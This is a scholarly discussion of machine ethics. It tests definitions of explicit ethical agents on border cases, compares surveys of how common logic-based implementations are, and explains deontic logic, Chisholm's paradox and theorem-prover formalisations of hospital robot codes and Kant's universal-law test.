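- An explicit agent sorts its options along ethical lines. If it permits one option, it permits every option that is ethically equivalent, and it never treats a permissible option as equivalent to a forbidden one. At least one option lies outside both *G*β and *C*, so the machine can do something wrong without being defective.

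A robot floor cleaner that meets a toddler at the top of some stairs can wait, turn back or push past, and *G*β contains only the first two options. If the manufacturer can guarantee that the cleaner never pushes past, doing so would be a defect, and the cleaner is an implicit agent. If the manufacturer can say only that the cleaner generally avoids pushing past, doing so is wrong but not a defect, and the cleaner is an explicit agent if it sorts its options correctly. No machine can be both in the same choice, because an explicit agent must have at least one wrong option that is not a defect, and an implicit agent has none. Moor, by contrast, thought the difference might sometimes be only a matter of degree.

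The same program could run in both cleaners. On this test, a machine would stop counting as an explicit agent once someone proved that it always behaves well. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept such consequences because they are mainly interested in liability. Product defect law can deal with a machine that breaks a guarantee, but they think a machine that makes its own ethical decisions calls for something closer to a standard of due care. This distinction may be sensible for a court, but it is a poor test of reasoning, because a person whose honesty is completely predictable can still reason about what honesty requires.

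Tolmeijer and colleagues' criterion is more useful here, with two additions. The premise should apply to varied situations, as Moor requires, and it should affect what the machine does.

### Four border cases

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a model trained on past hiring decisions would shortlist 30 of the men and 18 of the women. Its developers retrain it with a penalty for any gap above five percentage points between the two shortlisting rates, and it now shortlists 26 men and 21 women. The training code contained the premise that men and women should have similar chances, but the finished model scores one CV at a time and doesn't compare the rates, so it is an implicit agent, like the cash machine.

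To count as explicit, the hiring model would have to contain the premise while it runs. It could store a record of whom it had shortlisted, a limit on the gap, and a rule for reconsidering its choices as the gap approached the limit. The criterion gives no clear answer if the developers set different pass marks, say 60 for men and 55 for women, because these numbers put the premise into effect but nothing in the program connects them with fairness. It is also unclear whether the training code counts as part of the program if the company retrains the model every night.

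In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield classes robots that stop for people as implicit agents. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues similarly say that a car programmed always to avoid people is not doing any ethical reasoning. But a machine that is likely to meet situations its designers could not anticipate needs some way to evaluate its options, Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*.

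An explicit version of the car would represent injury to people as something to avoid and work out from this when to brake. It might brake less sharply with a motorcyclist close behind, or break a traffic rule to prevent a serious accident. Renaming a variable from "obstacle" to "person with a right to life" would change nothing, because the car would drive exactly as before. But "brake for people" is already a crude normative premise, and the designers could add exceptions for motorcyclists, ice, and so on. A long enough list of exceptions might handle as many situations as a general principle would, and the criterion does not specify when the car becomes explicit. Formosa and Ryan's car, which swerves towards the smaller number of pedestrians, is a borderline case for the same reason.

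Winfield's own robot simulates the consequences of each possible next action, computes how much harm each would do, and chooses between them by fixed rules for minimising harm. Suppose a similar robot sees someone walking towards an open trapdoor. It predicts a harm of 10 if it carries on with its task and 2 if it blocks the person's way, so it blocks the way. Winfield considers his robot an explicit agent, but he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can neither choose its rules nor justify its decisions.

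Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would disagree, because they classify a machine that receives a table of utilities and picks the highest as only implicit, even if it infers the numbers itself but without autonomy. They are right that the arithmetic proves little, since the robot would do the same calculation if the numbers stood for battery use. To be explicit, it has to represent what could happen to the person, connect the score with that outcome, and apply a rule that less harm is better. Winfield's robot seems to do this in a limited way, and the objection about autonomy does not show otherwise. A program like JEREMY is a doubtful case, because it contains a utilitarian rule but gets every estimate of pleasure from its user. It is unclear under the criterion whether a machine holds a moral premise if only the people around it know what its numbers mean.

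The hardest case is a language model that gives a moral reason before refusing. When the man asks for a fake nude of his colleague, the model writes that she has not consented and that the picture could humiliate her, and then it declines. These reasons may not have affected the refusal, since the model might have declined whatever it had written first. To count as explicit, the model would have to represent the woman's lack of consent, either in the text or somewhere in its network, and the refusal would have to depend on that representation.

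Researchers could test the written reason by editing it to say that she had consented and letting the model continue. If the model still refused, the sentence about consent was probably not decisive, though the one about humiliation might have been. If it complied, the sentence about consent mattered, at least in that conversation. The criterion does not specify how often or how much a reason must matter. It also leaves open how to classify a model if the written reason makes no difference but the network tracks consent in a way that nobody has identified.

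### Stated rules and learned dispositions

If an ethical reasoner must hold moral premises that people can identify, a program with stated rules qualifies easily. The four-line program for the refused tablet, for example, states in its fourth line when to notify the nurse. Whether a learned system qualifies depends on how easily a person can read what it has learned. The small program trained on the nurse's records has one adjustable number, so its rule is easy to state. It reminds the resident only if the harm at stake exceeds his understanding. A large neural network may be just as disposed to respect informed refusals, but someone would have to find what in it produces that disposition before counting it as an ethical reasoner.

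Moor did not intend to exclude such networks, since he thought a machine might acquire ethical knowledge by training a neural net. Tolmeijer and colleagues included learned systems in their survey if these were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. People exclude these networks when they read "explicit" as "written down where people can find it", which confuses what a machine represents with what people have discovered about it.

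That reading also favours some moral theories over others. Particularists could point to the kind carer who came back half an hour later. She might be unable to name a premise she had applied, yet she had clearly thought about how to treat the resident. Researchers who require identifiable premises will therefore more readily count logic-based systems as machine ethics, and may exclude some learned systems before comparing how well the two types behave.

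## What "logic-based" means and how common such methods are

"Formal", "rule-based", "symbolic" and "top-down" describe different features of a system, though people who describe machine ethics as mostly logic-based often treat them as near synonyms. We therefore can't infer much about how common one feature is from how common another is.

### Five descriptions of a method

A formal method has mathematically precise statements and steps. A logic-based method is a formal method that writes facts and norms as sentences in a defined language and draws conclusions from them by fixed rules of inference. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a home robot, built by Van Dang and colleagues, whose method is formal but not logic-based. When someone orders food, the robot looks up the person's health and scores each possible action from −5 to 5 on each of Asimov's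 three laws. It adds the three scores and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a man with diabetes orders a robot to fetch him a large cake. Fetching it might score −3 for the harm, 5 for obeying him and 0 for the robot's own safety, for a total of 2. Refusing might score 3, −5 and 0, for a total of −2. The robot therefore fetches the cake, even though Asimov's laws rank avoiding harm above obedience. A program that reasoned from the laws in their stated order would refuse. The designer could choose numbers that prevent this result, but the robot would still decide by adding scores rather than by logical inference.

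In computing, a rule-based system works through if-then rules, like the four-line program for the refused tablet, but some logic-based systems do not. Grandi and colleagues (2023) wrote an agent's values and goals in temporal logic, whose sentences can state that something always holds or eventually happens. A sentence such as "the resident is never alone in the bath" is true or false of a whole plan. The agent compares plans on its highest-ranked value first, and on the next only if there is a tie, instead of using if-then rules to link situations to actions.

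"Rule-based" also has a moral sense. Zhong and colleagues use it for any system guided by duties or regulations, whatever its technique. Thornton and colleagues' software for self-driving cars (2017) is rule-based in this sense because it takes account of traffic law. It is not symbolic, because it doesn't draw conclusions from statements such as "the light is red". Instead, it gives each violation a numerical penalty and looks for the best overall course. The penalty depends on the vehicle's role, so an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light.

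A symbolic system doesn't have to be top-down. Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed the public about dilemmas, such as whether a self-driving car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians. They then used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, to produce one version of the rules for machines and another for people to read. The rules are symbolic and logic-based, but they came from the survey answers, so Zhong and colleagues classify the work as hybrid.

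"Top-down" describes only where the principles come from. A developer who instructs a chatbot in ordinary English to respect people's refusals is working top-down, but the instruction is not formal.

"Formal" is the least informative of the five words. Nearly every program in machine ethics is formal in the broad sense, including those that learn from rewards, because a computer needs precise instructions. The word is more informative if it applies only to systems whose moral premises someone has stated in a formula or a formal language. That definition would exclude a neural network that learned from moral dilemmas, however exact the mathematics of its training. A logic-based system also need not be deontological. Berreby and colleagues (2017) wrote both Kant's ethics and two kinds of utilitarianism as logical rules.

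### The survey of 2020

The best-known figures on technique come from Tolmeijer and colleagues. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents". They kept 37 of the 706 results. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that qualified, which brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

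To be included in the survey, a paper had to implement a system, describe one in enough detail for someone else to build it, or offer a language for writing ethical cases. Ethical behaviour had to be the paper's main focus, and the system had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. The survey excluded purely theoretical papers, whole books, theses, and simulations in which researchers watched for ethics to emerge among artificial agents.

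Two computer scientists classified the techniques. The team also sent a draft to 45 system authors and asked whether the classification was right. Eighteen replied, and 12 suggested changes or extra citations, mostly minor. The team then changed how it had classified six features across four papers.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that logical reasoning was the most common technique and that only about 10% of authors relied on learning alone. Their table of techniques has 50 entries because one paper by the Andersons and Armen describes two programs.

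| Technique | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rule system alone | 6 |
| Other kinds of logic, with no non-logical technique | 13 |
| Logic combined with a non-logical technique | 14 |
| Optimisation alone (a formula picks the best-scoring action) | 6 |
| Learning alone | 5 |
| Case-based reasoning alone (comparison with earlier cases) | 3 |
| Probabilistic reasoning, alone or with optimisation | 2 |
| Inductive logic with optimisation, given no overall label | 1 |

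Logic appears in 33 of the 50 entries (66%), or 34 if the unlabelled one counts. It is the only technique in 19 (38%). Most approaches in this table are therefore logic-based only if the term includes those that combine logic with other techniques.

Some of the mixed approaches use very little logic. In Winfield's robot, for example, the logical rules matter only when some actions are safer for people than others, and most of the computation is simulation and arithmetic.

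The total depends heavily on whether rule systems count as logic-based. Six entries are plain rule systems, and in nine of the mixtures rules are the only logical part. Without these 15, 18 entries remain, or 36%. Someone could reasonably leave them out, since a short list of if-then rules uses hardly any of what logicians study. But Tolmeijer and colleagues note that programmers typically implement the other logics as rule systems too, so the same program could land in either group depending on how its authors described it.

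The survey also shows that logic-based and top-down approaches only partly overlap. Nine of the 30 top-down entries use no logic, including JEREMY and Van Dang's home robot. Of the 33 entries that do use logic, 12 are hybrid or bottom-up. For instance, Malle and colleagues' work on social norms (2017) takes a bottom-up approach using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

The survey came out in December 2020, but the newest systems in its table date from 2018. It describes the field before large language models became widely used and before most of the work on reinforcement learning.

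### Counts since then

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues surveyed the field again, aiming for a representative rather than complete overview and focusing on single agents. Their table of decision methods has 52 entries, including one repeat, of which 25 (48%) are logic-based. The next most common methods are reinforcement learning, with six entries, and utility-based methods, with five. Including another three entries that use inductive logic programming raises the logic-based share to 54%.

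A few researchers account for much of the logical work. Selmer Bringsjord wrote or co-wrote four of the 25 entries and Luís Moniz Pereira three, while two are by researchers who also co-wrote the survey. Tolmeijer and colleagues limited this effect by including only the fullest paper when an author had described similar systems several times, though this left out some work, such as Guarini's later research on explaining neural networks. Even with this rule, the Andersons account for five of the 50 entries in the older table.

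The share of logic-based methods also varies by date. In the table by Zhong and colleagues, 23 of the 44 entries from 2020 or earlier are logic-based. Of the eight entries from 2021 onwards, two are logic-based and three use reinforcement learning. Eight entries from a selective list are too few to establish a trend, but a review devoted to reinforcement learning gives firmer evidence that this approach is growing.

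In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with either a name for machine ethics or "value alignment". They got 605 results and considered only work published before 4 January 2024. They give the final number of papers as 62 in the introduction, but as 48 where they describe the selection. The tables cite about 50 different works, so 48 is probably closer. They found that publications had risen steadily since 2020 and peaked in 2023.

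Tolmeijer and colleagues list only two systems that use reinforcement learning. Within a few years, then, researchers produced about as much work on this technique as the older survey covers in total. Adding these 50 or so papers to the older table would cut logic's share from two thirds to about one third, but that figure would be too low because it leaves out logic-based papers from the same years. A fair comparison would need one search covering every technique up to the same date.

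It would also require deciding what counts as ethics. In several of the papers on reinforcement learning, an agent crosses a grid and has to avoid forbidden squares. In two, it plays a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong, and in another, a robot chef learns what its owner likes to eat. Vishwanath and colleagues often found it hard to see such examples as specifically about ethics. They also report that most of the papers do not state their ethical specification explicitly, so many might have failed the older survey's test of explicit sensitivity to ethical variables even if they had been published in time to be included.

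Newer designs can belong to both groups, in which case a survey that gives each system one label describes only part of the design. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent that learns from rewards but has an ethics module governed by a reasoning unit that works with normative reasons.

### How the surveys classify the same system

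Researchers who survey the field also disagree about older systems. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reviewed implementations qualitatively and sorted 11 of them by technique, too few for a useful percentage. He warns that it is hard to say definitively which technique a system uses, partly because many researchers do not release their code.

Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robot (2018) fits several categories. Every few seconds, it simulates the results of its next action. If it predicts a breach of one of Asimov's laws, it gives that outcome a negative score, with the worst scores for harm to people, and makes a new plan. One can call this method rule-based because it uses laws, utility-based because it scores outcomes, or optimisation because it searches for the best score.

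| System | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Nallur | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderelst and Winfield's robot | Optimisation | Rule-based | Utility-based |
| Cointe and colleagues' agents, which judge their own and others' actions | Rules with knowledge representation | Constraint satisfaction and normative agents | Logic-based |
| Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's agent, which sorts actions with a neural network | Learning | Not listed | Logic-based and hybrid |
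| Noothigattu and colleagues' model of collective preferences | Inductive logic with optimisation | Not listed | Supervised learning |

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's agent is the repeated entry in the table by Zhong and colleagues. It has a neural network inside a belief-desire-intention agent, a design in which a program works from stored beliefs, goals and plans. Eight other entries under logic also build on this design. Researchers who regard it mainly as a way of organising software rather than as a logic would count fewer logic-based methods. Such disagreements could easily change the total by several entries, so a difference between 48% and 54% means very little.

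### The claim the evidence supports

The older survey's search favoured people who call their work machine ethics. It could easily miss a team that described the same kind of research as value alignment or safe reinforcement learning. Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves describe the field as clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and have little contact with other clusters. Following up related work probably didn't correct the bias, because a search that starts inside one cluster will tend to find more work from that cluster.

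The requirement for explicit ethical variables probably also favours logic-based methods, because their premises are written down. In discussing the survey's limitations, Tolmeijer and colleagues describe its scope as theories "directly programmed into the machine", which would exclude much work based on machine learning. It is unclear how strictly they applied this, since their table includes several neural networks.

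All these surveys count papers, so they don't measure how many people use each system. Bringsjord and Taylor (2012) designed a logic of divine commands to regulate a robot soldier. Their software can check proofs but cannot find them, so it cannot determine on its own whether the robot may destroy a particular building. This system has one entry in the table by Zhong and colleagues, as does the language model Delphi.

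Most of the systems in the older survey were also far from everyday use. More than half of the authors evaluated their work only informally or not at all, and about three quarters of the systems needed someone to prepare the input by hand. Zhong and colleagues add that some logical papers only describe an idea or implement part of it. So although the counts are good evidence of what researchers chose to write about, they are poor evidence of which methods control machines that people rely on.

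Most published machine-ethics implementations up to 2018 that handle ethics explicitly can reasonably be called logic-based, if the term includes rule systems and mixtures of logic with other methods. About two thirds of them used some logic, and just under two fifths used only logic. In the broader selection from 2025, logic is still easily the largest group but makes up only about half, and neither survey shows a majority for logic among work published since 2021. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) provides an updated survey of implementations, which may include a more recent figure.

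## Obligation and permission in deontic logic

The four-line program for the refused tablet can derive that the robot should notify the nurse. But ordinary logic treats "the robot should notify the nurse" as a single proposition with no internal structure, so it has no logical connection to "the robot may keep quiet". To make the program treat the two as incompatible, a programmer has to add a rule, and then another for every other duty. Deontic logic replaces these separate rules with general rules for reasoning about obligation. It treats "it is obligatory that" as an operator, which turns one proposition into another.

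### Operators, axioms and acceptable worlds

Let *n* stand for "the robot notifies the nurse" and O*n* for "it is obligatory that the robot notifies the nurse". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", logicians usually define the other notions in terms of O:

- Forbidden: F*n* means O¬*n*.
- Permitted: P*n* means ¬O¬*n*.
- Optional: ¬O*n* ∧ ¬O¬*n*.

If the robot must notify the nurse, notifying the nurse is permitted but not optional. One could equally start from permission and define O*n* as ¬P¬*n*, since a duty is something one may not omit.

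According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), comparisons between obligation and necessity go back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought, and Georg Henrik von Wright developed the comparison into a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. An important difference is that whatever is necessary is true, but people break their obligations, so *n* does not follow from O*n* ("*n* is obligatory").

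The best-known system is standard deontic logic. It contains ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens (from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*), and adds three principles:

- The distribution axiom, O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, so is its second half.
- The no-conflict axiom, O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
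- The necessitation rule. If *p* is a theorem, then O*p* is a theorem too.

With one moral premise added, these settle whether the robot may hide the tablet in the resident's porridge. Let *h* be "the robot hides the tablet in the resident's porridge without telling him" and *d* be "the robot deceives the resident".

1. *h* → *d*. This is a matter of definition, since hiding the tablet in this way is a form of deception.
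2. ¬*d* → ¬*h*. From line 1, by propositional logic.
3. O(¬*d* → ¬*h*). From line 2, by necessitation.
4. O¬*d* → O¬*h*. From line 3, by distribution.
5. O¬*d*. The moral premise: deceiving the resident is forbidden.
6. O¬*h*. From lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens.

Line 6 means that hiding the tablet is forbidden. All the moral content comes from line 5, and a consequentialist who rejects that line can accept the rest. Necessitation can be applied to line 2 only because that line follows from a definition. If a programmer applied the rule to an ordinary fact, such as "the resident has refused", the program would derive a duty for him to refuse.

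Logicians interpret the operators with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to a given world, the acceptable worlds are those where everything obligatory in the given world happens. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds, P*p* if it holds in at least one, and F*p* if it holds in none. In the porridge case, every world with a hidden tablet contains deception and no acceptable world does, so no acceptable world contains a hidden tablet. The no-conflict axiom holds because each world must have at least one acceptable world, and *p* and ¬*p* cannot both be true there.

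Some of the system's results look odd. For example, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, because in every world where someone posts the letter, it is also true that they post it or burn it. The legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, known for prima facie duties) pointed out this problem in 1944. It is fairly harmless while the duty to post the letter still holds, because burning the letter breaks that duty. It would matter if a program passed only the weaker duty on to another program.

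### When someone has already broken a duty

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a more serious problem, a kind of situation that standard deontic logic cannot represent consistently. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a hospital version. Let *s* be "Jones performs the life-saving surgery" and *t* be "Jones tells the patient he is going to perform it".

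1. O*s*. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬*s* → O¬*t*. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*. He doesn't perform it.

All four statements could easily be true in a real hospital. In standard deontic logic, however, they lead to a contradiction:

5. O*s* → O*t*. From line 2, by distribution.
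6. O*t*. From lines 1 and 5, by modus ponens.
7. O¬*t*. From lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens.
8. ¬O¬*t*. From line 6, by the no-conflict axiom. This contradicts line 7.

The operator governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3. Making the two match does not fix the translation, because one of them then follows from another line, whereas in English none of the four statements follows from the others. If line 3 becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1 alone, and so does the opposite recommendation, O(¬*s* → *t*). If line 2 becomes *s* → O*t*, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true.

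Dyadic deontic logic avoids the contradiction with a two-place operator. O(*p*|*q*) means "given *q*, it ought to be that *p*". In the version that goes back to Bengt Hansson and Lennart Åqvist, possible worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(*p*|*q*) is true if *p* holds in the best worlds where *q* holds. For Jones, a sensible ranking from best to worst would be:

1. He operates and tells the patient he will.
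2. He operates without telling the patient.
3. He neither operates nor says that he will.
4. He says he will operate and then doesn't.

Jones operates in the best world, so he ought to operate. In the best world where he operates, he tells the patient, so O(*t*|*s*) is true. In the best world where he doesn't operate, he says nothing, so O(¬*t*|¬*s*) is true. These duties are consistent with one another and with the fact that he doesn't operate, because each concerns the best of a different set of worlds.

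However, conditional duties become harder to act on. A hospital robot needs to know what Jones ought to do now, given that he is not going to operate. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) notes that deriving a plain duty from a conditional duty and a fact is difficult in logics based on rankings. Allowing this step while also keeping the plain duty to tell the patient, which holds in the best world, would bring back the contradiction.

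Carmo and Jones designed another dyadic logic for such cases. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) describes the first theorem prover for it. The prover translates the logic's formulas into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that existing provers can handle. *Deontic Logic*, a survey chapter on later systems, calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because that logic is no longer considered a standard.

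### When two duties conflict

Standard deontic logic can produce a contradiction even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose the care home has ordered the robot to report every refusal, and the robot has promised the resident to keep today's refusal private. If both duties hold, then O*n* and O¬*n* are both true, which the no-conflict axiom rules out.

Even without that axiom, the robot's two duties would make everything obligatory, including locking the resident in his room. For any proposition *q*, the formula *n* → (¬*n* → *q*) is a theorem of propositional logic, because *n* and ¬*n* are never true together. Applying necessitation once and distribution twice gives O*n* → (O¬*n* → O*q*). Conditional obligation does not help either when both duties apply in the same circumstances, because even in the best worlds where those circumstances hold, the robot cannot both report the refusal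 and keep it private.

A defender of the standard system can answer that O should stand only for what the robot must do all things considered, not for prima facie duties like those that the order and the promise create. This restores consistency, but someone must then weigh the duties before applying the logic. Other logicians weaken the distribution axiom so that a conflict between two duties doesn't make everything obligatory, or use rules that allow exceptions, which requires a different kind of logic.

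### Codes for two hospital robots

Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello wanted robots to perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. Their *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* was among the papers at the symposium where machine ethics took shape (AAAI, 2005). Their 2006 article explains the approach for a wider readership.

In standard deontic logic, O*n* means that something ought to happen but doesn't specify who ought to make it happen. John Horty's logic has two further operators, "this agent sees to it that *p*" and "this agent ought to see to it that *p*". *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes how researchers who needed to specify the agent chose Horty's logic and encoded Murakami's proof rules for it in Athena, an interactive theorem prover.

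Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate ethical codes for a hypothetical case in which two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. One robot looks after a woman on life support who should recover, and the other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. The first robot could end life support so that five other people can have the woman's organs, and the second could delay the drug to save money. The best outcome in the researchers' ranking is that neither robot harms its patient. Delaying the drug is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst. They then used a theorem prover to check, for each code, whether the best outcome follows.

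| Code | Duties it contains | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh, first robot only | End life support | No |
| Humane, second robot only | Do not delay the drug | No |
| Harsh, both robots | End life support; delay the drug | No |
| Humane, both robots | Do not end life support; do not delay the drug | Yes |

The second code fails because it leaves the first robot unregulated. The prover's "no" means only that the good outcome does not follow from this code, and the woman might still survive. Under the fourth code, each robot has a duty to spare its patient. Bringsjord and colleagues also assume that the robots fulfil their "stringent" obligations, those they are obliged to have. With that assumption, both patients get the care they need and the best outcome follows.

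People settled nearly all the ethical questions here by writing the codes and ranking the outcomes, and anyone can check the prover's four answers by hand. The example also assumes that the robots do as they ought, which a real robot might fail to do, for instance by confusing two patients' names. Finding out whether its software behaves as assumed is a separate task, for which engineers can use model checking.

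The method would be more useful with a code too long for people to check by hand. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a real application to need at most about four million formulas, including general truths and details such as the hospital's floor plan, and thought provers could already handle that many fast enough. When a prover cannot produce a result, the robot is supposed to stop and consult people. This precaution is sensible in many settings, but in intensive care, stopping may still delay the pain relief.

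They also acknowledge that their robots had no rules for what to do after someone has behaved wrongly, and use Chisholm's puzzle to show how difficult such rules are to formulate. The logic they describe cannot express even Asimov's first law, which needs a formula about every robot, human and state of affairs: if the state of affairs would injure the human, the robot ought to see to it that it does not occur.

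Dyoub and colleagues are only partly right to object that deontic logics suit ethical systems built on permissions and prohibitions but not consequentialist ones. One of the four codes is a harsh utilitarian one, and the logic can express its duty to end life support as easily as any other duty. But someone must first add up the lives at stake to find out whether utilitarianism really requires this, because the logic does not do that calculation.

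### A prover for Kant's universal-law test

Programmers who follow this approach have to write down each duty separately. Kant's Formula of Universal Law is a single test for many acts, under which people may act only on a maxim (a principle of action) that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay it, lenders would stop believing such promises, so anyone who makes one relies on others not doing the same.

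Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added this test as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic. The work uses Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover, and builds on the LogiKEy project, a framework for developing deontic logics in higher-order logic that is the subject of *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). Singh's own part took about 100 lines of code. The definitions are as follows:

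- A maxim consists of circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*, as in "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".
- A person wills a maxim if they do *A* in every world where *C* holds.
- A maxim is effective for a person if *G* comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim.
- A maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.
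- The axiom is that every well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

The test of effectiveness comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. On another reading of Kant, a maxim fails only if universalising it would make the act impossible. That reading rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would die out, but it doesn't rule out killing, which would still be possible however many people did it. Korsgaard's test rules out a mother killing her crying children in order to sleep because, if all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her.

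Before adding the axiom, Singh used a program that searches for counterexamples to confirm that the axiom did not already follow from the dyadic logic. Another search showed that the enlarged logic was consistent. The axiom is limited to well-formed maxims because Singh found that it produced a contradiction if it also covered maxims whose circumstances already include the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast".

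Singh's first test cases were a lie and a joke. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but only the liar's goal requires somebody to believe it. Singh supplied the premise that if everyone says a particular false thing, nobody will believe it. Universal lying would then defeat the liar's goal. Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible.

The next case is an old objection to Kant, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. A rule against lying seems to require telling him the truth. Korsgaard answers that the murderer is hiding his purpose and assumes that nobody has seen through him, so he will believe the lie even if everyone lies to murderers. Singh added premises to represent this argument, and Isabelle proved the lie permissible. However, according to a comment in the published proof, the prover did not use the common-sense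 premises, so the proof reaches Korsgaard's verdict without reproducing her reasoning.

Singh also compared three systems on eight tests, including whether each could prohibit violent acts and whether it ruled out contradictory obligations. The plain dyadic logic passed none, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. The perfect score is weak evidence because Singh wrote the tests and checked the system against them during development. Some philosophers would also dispute the test on contradictory obligations because they think a person's duties can really conflict.

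A larger difficulty is that the result depends on how the maxim is written. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes the test, because universalising it affects only people called John Doe. Singh accepts that the system cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant. The system also cannot turn a real situation into a maxim, so a person would have to do this before, for example, a military drone could use the system.

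### Judging an act together with its purpose

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, approaches the same test differently, using the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. In this logic, a maxim has the form For(act, purpose), and only maxims can be "permissible", "impermissible" or "obligatory". Olson evaluates maxims because most systems judge acts alone, and so cannot distinguish someone who cuts pollution out of duty from someone who does it for publicity. Olson leaves out circumstances because they make it too easy to tailor a maxim, as John Doe did.

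The logic universalises a maxim by replacing the agent, and anyone named in the purpose, with "everyone". Anyone else named in the act becomes "someone". It then assumes that the agent wills both the maxim and its universal version, and the maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows. In the main example, Karli falsely promises to repay her friend Jan in order to get money to travel. Olson supplies three background facts. Somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The proof runs roughly as follows:

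1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone.
2. Somebody else wants travel money, so in the world she wills, somebody else makes false promises.
3. In that world, nobody believes a promise to repay.
4. Karli therefore wills that her own promise will not get her the money.
5. In willing her own maxim, she also wills that it will.

Under a rule of the logic, nobody who wills something also wills its opposite, so the maxim is impermissible. Olson proves that murdering a rival candidate to secure a job is also impermissible, because somebody else who wants that job would then murder Karli. The third maxim, never helping anyone in order to have more leisure, is impermissible because Karli would not be alive if nobody helped anyone, and she has to be alive to will anything. A surgeon's maxim of cutting into a willing patient to save their life is permissible,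 although the same cut would be impermissible as a way of murdering a rival.

These proofs depend heavily on the background facts. If nobody believes a promise to repay unless all such promises are honest, one false promise anywhere would end lending. If the facts also included that someone had made a false promise, it would follow that an honest borrower also acts wrongly, because no promise could then secure a loan. Olson acknowledges the problem, since promising survives occasional cheats, and plans to add ways of expressing "few" and "most".

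The treatment of obligation is also awkward. Olson concludes from the leisure case that Karli must help someone, but the formula, read literally, obliges her to help someone in order to have leisure time. Under another rule, anyone who wills something also wills everything that follows from it, so a surgeon who wills an operation wills the scar. This leaves little room for the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, which the doctrine of double effect relies on.

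Olson presents the logic as a way to reduce how much ready-made moral intuition machines must be given, but admits that it may not remove the need for it. Someone still has to describe the act, and the logic might permit murder if it is described as "destroying a collection of cells". It is also disputed whether Kant's ethics can be reduced to a procedure at all. Computation sets another limit, because a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows from it, and no program can establish this in every case for a logic that can express "everyone" and "someone".

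### A simpler logic for machines with incomplete information

In October 2026, Engesser and Ciabattoni proposed a logic that gives up much of this expressive power to make computation easier. A duty or prohibition can apply only to a simple proposition, such as "the car moves right", or to another norm, and not to a combination made with "and", "or" or "not". They took this idea partly from the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, whose members held that a command has a single goal.

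The designer also states conditional norms such as O(*r*|*e*), where *r* is "the car moves right" and *e* is "an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind". When *e* is true, O*r* follows. Checking whether a set of such sentences can all be true is NP-complete, as it is in ordinary propositional logic. The worst cases can be slow, but engineers already have good software for such problems.

This language avoids several of the earlier difficulties. It cannot express Alf Ross's duty to post or burn the letter, so that problem does not arise. If the car ought to move right and is also forbidden to, both statements can be true without making anything else obligatory. The language also avoids the problem in Chisholm's case. A designer can write that Jones ought to operate, that he ought to tell the patient if he operates, and that he is forbidden to tell the patient if he doesn't operate. When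 he doesn't operate, only the prohibition on telling follows.

For each possible action, the car adds up the weights of the norms it would break, then chooses the action with the lowest total. For example, the duty to make way for an emergency vehicle might have weight 1, and the prohibition on moving right when a cyclist is there might have weight 2.

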